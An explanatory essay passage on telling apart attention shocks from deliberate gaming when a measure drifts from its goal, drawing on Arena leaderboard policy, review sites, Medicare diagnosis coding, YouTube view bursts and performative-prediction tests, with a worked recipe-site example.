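The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several versions before release and see the results privately. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of versions or require companies to publish every score, two of the main changes Singh and colleagues had asked for. If a model was first tested anonymously, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until it has received enough fresh votes after release, but the policy doesn't specify how many are enough. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised this label only when a company had tested more than ten versions at once, and only until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

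Arena has tightened other rules. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the score if the two differ. Once a public model enters testing, nobody can stop the test to avoid a poor result. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

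Arena now uses margins of error to show a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. This makes small leads easier to discount, but it doesn't correct for selection, because the range is centred on whatever score the company chose to publish.

The policy describes no adjustment for rising standards. The ranking may not need one, as long as voters' choices between two answers remain as stable as they were in 2024. But standards have become harder to track since May 2026, when the leaderboards began including votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests between two models. Arena counts only the votes from these chats that pick a winner, so none of them can be "both are bad". Pooling them with the other votes would lower the share of "both are bad" votes even if people were as demanding as ever.

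Arena also ranks models without asking people to vote on each new answer. Its *Product Changelog* records that AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, use reward models based on millions of its users' past preferences. If nobody retrains a reward model, its standards can't rise, so it avoids this kind of drift, but it keeps any bias in the votes it was trained on.

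## How can one tell which cause is at work, and does the remedy change?

Chatbot Arena's log showed that people had become harsher towards models that hadn't changed. Most measures come with much less evidence, often only the scores and, for a few items, a separate check of their true quality. Even perfect records of scores and true quality may not reveal why the two no longer match.

### One set of data, two explanations

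After the uneven attention shock in the model M = G + bA + e, the attention term *bA* has a variance of 4, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.41. Now suppose that there is no crowd, but that people inflate their own scores. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, represent such gaming by a term *mβγ*. Here *β* is the weight that a decision gives to the score, *γ* is a person's ability or willingness to game it, and *m* is how easily the score moves. With this term in place of attention, the model becomes

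$$M = G + m\beta\gamma + e.$$

If *mβγ* is also normally distributed with a variance of 4 and independent of *G*, scores and quality have exactly the same joint distribution as after the attention shock, so collecting more of the same data would not show which cause is at work. Changing how much the decision depends on the scores can distinguish them. If a review site halves the weight it gives to ratings and gaming caused the problem, the variance of the gaming term falls from 4 to 1 and the correlation rises to 0.58, whereas if a crowd caused it, the correlation stays at 0.41.

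*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the causal process has changed. It represents the process as a diagram in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on influences from outside the diagram. The paper doesn't discuss public attention, so the examples below are inferences.

- *Exogenous drift* is a change in the influences from outside the diagram, while every mechanism inside it stays the same. A viral video fits here if the rating responds to a given amount of attention as it did before.
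- *Endogenous drift* is a change in how a variable responds to its causes, as when people start searching for a symptom out of worry.
- *Target drift* is the same kind of change in the thing to be predicted. For example, fewer ill people may see a doctor over Christmas.
- *Confounder drift* is a change in a common cause of the measure and the goal. A cold spell may spread illness and also keep people at home with time to search.
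- *Structural drift* adds or removes a causal link, as when a review site's new list of trending places begins to send crowds to restaurants.

Barboza and colleagues compare exogenous drift to covariate drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcome stays intact. This comparison fails for an attention shock that nobody records. In the model, the uneven shock lowers the best estimate of quality from half the score to a sixth of it, so the relation between score and quality changes.

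Gaming is not a separate category. An owner who buys reviews because ratings now decide which restaurants the site recommends has added a causal link, but the trending list also adds one, even though it involves no gaming.

An unobserved common cause is especially troublesome. In a medical example from Barboza and colleagues, patients with severe disease are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, and doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. If a fifth of patients have severe disease, 65% of treated patients recover, compared with 77% of the untreated. If half have severe disease, the figures are 50% and 70%. The treatment now looks more harmful, although it helps every patient as much as before. Without a record of severity, nobody could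 tell this apart from a treatment that had really become worse, however many patients they observed.

A restaurant rating can mislead in the same way if a new business district attracts both better chefs and different reviewers. Telling the causes apart therefore requires an experiment or evidence other than the scores.

### Judge unchanged items again

If attention has changed the judges, their verdicts on unchanged items should change. If producers have learned to please the measure, verdicts on those items should stay the same while new items score higher than their quality warrants. Chen and colleagues used the frozen models on Chatbot Arena as the unchanged items.

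Rejudging only the top items can produce a false result. Suppose an editor asks new reviewers to judge last year's top 1% again. In the model without an attention shock, these items first scored 3.77 on average, but half of that was luck. Their new average would be 1.88, and the editor might conclude that reviewers had become harsher. The editor could avoid this mistake by also having a random sample judged again, because harsher reviewers would lower both groups' scores, while the loss of luck would lower only the winners' scores.

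Gaming can also raise the scores of items that haven't changed. If an old exam's questions leak, a class that takes it again will do better without knowing more about the subject. A publisher can buy reviews of a ten-year-old novel. The test therefore works best with items whose scores nobody has a reason to influence.

### Compare the timing with outside events and with changes in the stakes

Errors caused by attention should begin with an outside event and fade as interest fades. Errors caused by incentives should begin when the stakes change, for instance when a platform announces a bonus for high ratings, and last as long as the bonus does.

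The shape of a burst gives further information about how attention spread. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, studied daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. In their model, the rate of views is

$$\lambda(t) = V(t) + \sum_{t_i \le t} \mu_i\,\phi(t-t_i).$$

*V(t)* covers views that other viewers did not prompt, such as those that follow a newspaper story. The sum covers views prompted by earlier viewers. Viewer *i*, who watched at time $t_i$, influences $\mu_i$ other people, and *φ* describes how long people take to act on what they heard. Most act quickly but some take a very long time, so *φ(t)* is proportional to $1/t^{1+\theta}$.

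The model predicts three patterns of decline after a peak. If an outside event sends viewers who rarely share the video, views fall as $1/t^{1+\theta}$. If those viewers do share it, each wave of viewing prompts another and views fall more slowly, as $1/t^{1-\theta}$. If word of mouth alone produced the burst, views rise gradually before the peak and then fall as $1/t^{1-2\theta}$.

About 90% of the videos had little activity or only random variation. Crane and Sornette sorted the remaining half a million or so into three groups by the share of views that came on the busiest day, then measured how fast each video's views declined. The most common decay exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which all fit the model with θ = 0.4. Only the group with the slowest decline had grown substantially before the peak. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

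| Likely source of the burst | Share of views on the busiest day | Exponent of decline | Views on day 30 as a share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little sharing | 80% or more | 1.4 | 0.9% |
| Outside event, then sharing | 20–80% | 0.6 | 13% |
| Word of mouth | 20% or less | 0.2 | 51% |

"Outside" here means outside the network of viewers, so a video that YouTube itself features counts as having received an outside push.

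One can't tell from the shape of a burst whether someone caused it on purpose. Crane and Sornette attribute the fastest-fading bursts to "spam, chance, etc", which groups spam with lucky links. They also suggest using the method to measure the effect of marketing campaigns. Someone who buys thousands of clicks in a day will produce a spike much like one from a passing mention on television, and someone who buys a few more each day could imitate word of mouth.

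The boundaries between the groups are also somewhat arbitrary, as *Self-organization on social media* (2014) points out, although Crane and Sornette found that moving them made little difference. According to *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*, outside shocks and a system's own dynamics are usually closely entangled.

Sornette (2026) shows in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that total activity alone can't separate a surge of outside arrivals from a period in which each event triggers more events than usual. The intervals between events help, because triggered events tend to follow earlier ones after a typical delay. In simulations, a method that compared both explanations misclassified a fivefold surge of outside arrivals as self-sustaining growth in only 0.5% of cases, but it attributed 12.5% of internal bursts to outside arrivals. In a related test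 that included only the internal explanation, false alarms rose from 4% to 34% when the assumed delay was twice the true one.

Timing is also a misleading guide to the cause when attention and stakes change together, as they seem to have done for COVID-19 papers. The same problem can arise when a developer times a launch to coincide with a natural burst of attention.

### See whether the error grows with the reward

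In Frankel and Kartik's model, everyone's manipulation is proportional to *β*, the weight on the score. There is no reason to expect an error caused by outside attention to grow with the reward in this way. One can therefore compare places, periods or groups with different stakes to tell which cause is at work.

The cleanest comparison comes from assigning the rewards at random. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* reports a field experiment in which 1,557 people in Kenya used a phone app that recorded their calls and texts. The researchers randomly assigned them offers of payment for changing particular habits, such as making more outgoing calls in a week. Because the offers were random, news or the time of year could not explain why the groups behaved differently.

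Outside an experiment, a larger reward can also bring more attention. When a site recommends its highest-rated restaurants, it gives their owners more to gain from a high rating, but it also sends them more strangers. People may also misjudge the size of the reward. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

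A reward may raise scores by raising quality, because students can learn more when an exam matters. The diagnostic test should therefore measure the gap between score and quality. It also can't detect the effect of selection alone, which doesn't depend on anyone responding to a reward.

### See who gains

Gaming should produce errors that favour whoever can influence the score, while an attention shock should produce errors for people who gain nothing from them or are even harmed by them, as the prizewinning authors were when their ratings fell.

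Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, develop this idea for American health insurance. The government pays private insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses that patients don't have. This practice costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. In their model, an insurer chooses the share of patients *d* for whom it reports a diagnosis so as to maximise

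$$R(d) - \lambda\,c(d-d^*),$$

where *d\** is the true share, *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating and *λ* is the insurer's reluctance to game. Since *d\** is unknown, the data can't determine *λ*. A high reported share could mean heavy gaming or many sick patients.

Their example uses *R(d) = d* and *c(x) = x²*, so each insurer exaggerates by 1/(2*λ*). The first insurer has *λ* = 10 and a true share of 5%, so it reports 10%. The second has *λ* = 30 and a true share of 12%, so it reports about 14%. An auditor who looks only for high reported shares would investigate the second insurer, although it exaggerates a third as much as the first.

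Chang and colleagues instead estimate what each insurer would report about the same patients. The first insurer would report 17% for the second insurer's patients, which puts the two in the right order. In real Medicare data, insurers that ranked higher for suspected gaming tended to operate where more health-care providers were for-profit, a suspected cause of exaggeration. This supports the method but doesn't prove that any particular insurer cheated.

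The ranking requires three strong assumptions: the records include everything relevant about patients' health, each insurer has comparable patients, and all insurers face the same payments and costs. Outside attention could violate the first assumption. If a local news story makes patients in one town ask for a particular test, insurers there will report more diagnoses, and the increase may look like gaming in the ranking.

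People can also gain from manipulation that someone else arranged, like the popular GitHub projects that receive fake stars as camouflage.

### Vary the decision at random

Suppose a site features every restaurant rated above 4.5, and those restaurants then receive odd reviews. The cause could be the featuring or the high rating, since every featured restaurant has both. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that, in general, the effect of a prediction can't be separated from the effect of its inputs when a fixed rule determines the prediction from those inputs. If the site features some restaurants at random and records which ones, it can compare them with similar restaurants it didn't feature.

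This comparison detects performative drift, in which the system's own predictions change the data that it will see later. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, express it by letting the next distribution depend on the current model, $\theta_i$:

$$P(X_{i+1},Y_{i+1}) \sim D(\mathcal{P} \mid \theta_i).$$

They call drift from any other source *intrinsic*. Their checkerboard test looks for performative drift in a stream of cases, such as loan applications:

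1. The tester divides a feature, for example income, into bands. For the test, the system approves everyone in alternate bands and rejects everyone else, whatever its usual model would predict.
2. After a fixed number of cases, 1,000 by default, the approved and rejected bands swap.
3. Within each period, the test compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. If approval encourages similar people to apply, the approved bands should contain more of the applicants by the end.
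4. After many periods, a statistical test checks whether the changes differ between cases that the checkerboard classified correctly and those that it classified wrongly.

Swapping the bands matters because an outside trend is unlikely to reverse with every swap. A recession may bring in more low-income applicants, but it would do so whether or not the system was approving them that week.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Longer periods gave feedback more time to build up, which made it easier to detect. The test worked well despite sudden outside changes, unless they came more often than the swaps. When no performative drift was present, the test gave false positives in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. The researchers describe these rates as low, but 20% is much higher than one would expect at their significance level of 1%.

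They also added artificial feedback to real data sets. The test detected all but the weakest feedback in data on loans and drinking water. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of transactions belonged to the rarer class. No suitable data set with known performative drift existed, so the test's performance in real use is unknown. *Performative Prediction* (2023) also lists more versatile tests as future work.

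The checkerboard test has other drawbacks. Once people have fully adapted to a model, the data stop changing and the test detects no effect, even if the model has had a large one. The test also requires deliberate mistakes. Rejecting good borrowers is costly, and some experiments would be indefensible. No hospital could randomly assign predictions that patients will probably die, for example, because Fybish and Susnjak describe how such a prediction can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which then makes the prediction come true.

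A positive result would still not show whether attention or optimisation was the cause. Featuring a restaurant may bring in many strangers, or it may give the owner a reason to buy reviews, and both would count as performative drift. To tell them apart, the site would have to vary exposure and reward independently. For example, it could show some restaurants to more people without telling the owners, and tell other owners that their rating will not affect their position for the next three months.

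### Repairs for a change in attention

The most general remedy is to recalibrate, which means re-estimating the relation between measure and goal from recent data. As with Google Flu Trends, this can reduce errors even if their cause remains unknown, but it requires new measurements of the goal and may come too late to correct for a brief spike.

Dividing totals such as votes or likes by exposure can help. Suppose 10,000 regular viewers see a video and 5% of them like it. A popular site then sends 90,000 strangers, of whom 2% like it. The number of likes rises from 500 to 2,300, while the rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. Both changes are misleading, since the video and the regulars' opinion of it are the same. The video site needs to calculate a separate rate for each audience, which it can do only if it records where viewers came from.

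Relative judgments, such as choosing between two answers on Chatbot Arena, protect against a shared change in standards. They help less when publicity favours one item or when newcomers have different tastes.

Waiting is the easiest remedy, but it can take a long time and doesn't correct a running total. Crane and Sornette's exponents imply that a burst of views from an outside event almost disappears within a month if people don't share the video, while a burst from word of mouth still brings half as many views per day after a month as it did on the first day.

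Yelp combines several of these ideas. It pauses posts on some pages that go viral, and in 2025 it removed more than 80,000 reviews from pages with alerts about public attention. It also placed 363 alerts on pages where it suspected trading in reviews, for example because many suspicious positive reviews came from a single internet address, and it closed nearly 2,000 accounts linked to review exchanges or similar activity. These figures don't show how often Yelp mistakes one problem for the other.

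### Repairs for optimisation pressure

When people respond to the measure, the best repair may be to use it less. In the simplest version of Frankel and Kartik's model, the score is *G + βγ*, where *β* is the weight the decision-maker puts on the score, and *G* and *γ* are independent with variance 1. A decision-maker who has seen only honest scores will set *β* to 1. People then game the score so heavily that the average squared error is 1, no better than ignoring the score.

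If the decision-maker re-estimates the relation, the best multiplier for the new data is $1/(1+\beta^2)$. Repeated updates settle at *β* = 0.68, where re-estimating gives the same multiplier again. The average squared error is then 0.32. Setting *β* to 0.59 would reduce the error to 0.29, because the lower multiplier discourages some of the gaming.

Underusing the score gains little in this example, but the example shows how the remedies differ. If the extra error came from attention and its variance stayed at 1 whatever the decision-maker did, a single new estimate would give the best weight, 0.5, and any lower weight would add error.

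Keeping to the lower weight is difficult. At *β* = 0.59, the data suggest a weight of 0.74, so the decision-maker will be tempted to raise it, and people will then game the score more. Competition adds to the temptation, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose business to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore mention government intervention as a possible solution.

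A decision-maker can also limit selection, for example by training a model for fewer steps, comparing fewer versions of it or choosing at random among the best-scoring options. This helps even when nobody is cheating. It doesn't stop people from buying reviews, though it may make a top position worth less to them.

Audits work best when cheating leaves evidence, such as an offer of payment. In 2023 the American government spent about $101 million on auditing the diagnoses that insurers reported, a tiny amount compared with the estimated losses. Chang and colleagues' ranking method could help auditors decide where to look first, but a high rank shouldn't count as proof of cheating.

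It also helps to choose measures that are harder to move. In the Kenyan experiment, people found it easier to change how many texts they sent than how many calls they made, and easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones. Complex measures, such as how much call length varied, were harder to change than simple averages. The researchers built a model that gave less weight to easily changed behaviour. When people learned how the decision rule worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for this one. Giving less weight to some behaviour loses information, and there is no reason to accept that loss if the only problem is outside attention, because an unfamiliar crowd isn't looking for the easiest behaviour to fake.

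### What the wrong repair can do

Retraining can fail to correct drift if people adapt to every new version. In the simple model above, the weight settled after repeated updates, but it never does if people respond three times as strongly, so that the score is *G + 3βγ*. A high weight leads to heavy gaming, so the next estimate gives the score a low weight. The gaming then nearly stops, the score looks reliable again, and the weight goes back up. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* likewise found in simulations that periodic retraining could be slow to settle or never settle.

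Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, show a different danger when a model labels its own training data. Suppose a college's data contain two qualified and two unqualified students. Four new applicants prepare specifically for the admission model, which accepts them all. Only three are qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. People label two more students, one of them as qualified. The share of students labelled "qualified" has now risen from 50% to 70%, so the next model accepts applicants more readily.

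If the model's own labels sufficiently outnumber human ones, it eventually accepts everyone. Under some conditions, the share of applicants who are actually qualified also falls, because an easier standard gives them less reason to improve. Xie and Zhang assume that preparation makes applicants better. Tricks that only raised their scores would presumably do more harm. Xie and Zhang's remedy is to label each applicant as qualified at random, with the probability that the model estimates, which keeps acceptance stable.

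The opposite mistake is to treat a new audience as cheats. When Wikipedia's rapid growth brought many newcomers, its editors adopted stricter quality controls and automated tools for rejecting edits. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) found evidence that these measures had contributed to a fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. According to a summary of that work, *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013), the proportion of newcomers who were desirable contributors had not changed since 2006. Wikipedia did need protection from vandals, and edits differ from ratings, but a review site that bans everyone who arrives after a viral story could lose good reviewers in the same way.

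### An invented case

A recipe site shows each recipe's average rating as a proxy for how well the recipe works, which a test kitchen checks for a random sample. In March, a television programme features the site and brings in many new visitors. In April, the site announces a bonus for authors whose recipes earn high ratings. By June, the correlation between new ratings and the kitchen's scores has fallen from 0.70 to 0.45, although the kitchen finds the recipes no better or worse than before.

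The site has 200 old recipes that nobody can edit and that don't qualify for the bonus. New ratings of these have fallen by 0.2 stars, so the judges have probably changed. New ratings of the recipes that do qualify have risen by 0.3 stars, an unexplained increase of 0.5 stars relative to the old recipes.

The timing suggests separate causes. Ratings of the old recipes fell in the week of the programme and have begun to recover. Ratings of the other recipes started to rise when the site announced the bonus and are still high.

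The bonus is $20 for a dessert and $5 for a soup, and the unexplained increase in ratings is also four times as large for desserts (0.8 stars) as for soups (0.2 stars). The programme was mostly about desserts, but among the old recipes, ratings of desserts and soups fell equally, which suggests that attention does not explain the difference.

Forty authors account for most of the increase. Many of their five-star ratings come from accounts that have never rated anyone else. But one of the forty has reviewers who have been active for years, and the test kitchen also gives her recipes high scores, so the site has no reason to accuse her.

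Finally, the site suspends the bonus for a random half of the authors for two months and pays them a fixed amount instead. The unexplained increase falls from 0.5 stars to 0.1 in that group and stays at 0.5 in the other. The bonus therefore seems to cause about four-fifths of the increase.

The site ends the bonus for ratings and pays authors a flat fee. It investigates the suspicious accounts and removes ratings it can show are fake. It also adds 0.2 stars to ratings from the new audience, checks this correction against the old recipes every month, and drops it once the difference disappears. It doesn't restrict newcomers, because they seem only to rate slightly more harshly. If the correlation with the kitchen's scores is still low in the autumn, the site will have to look for another cause, such as a change in how it asks for ratings.
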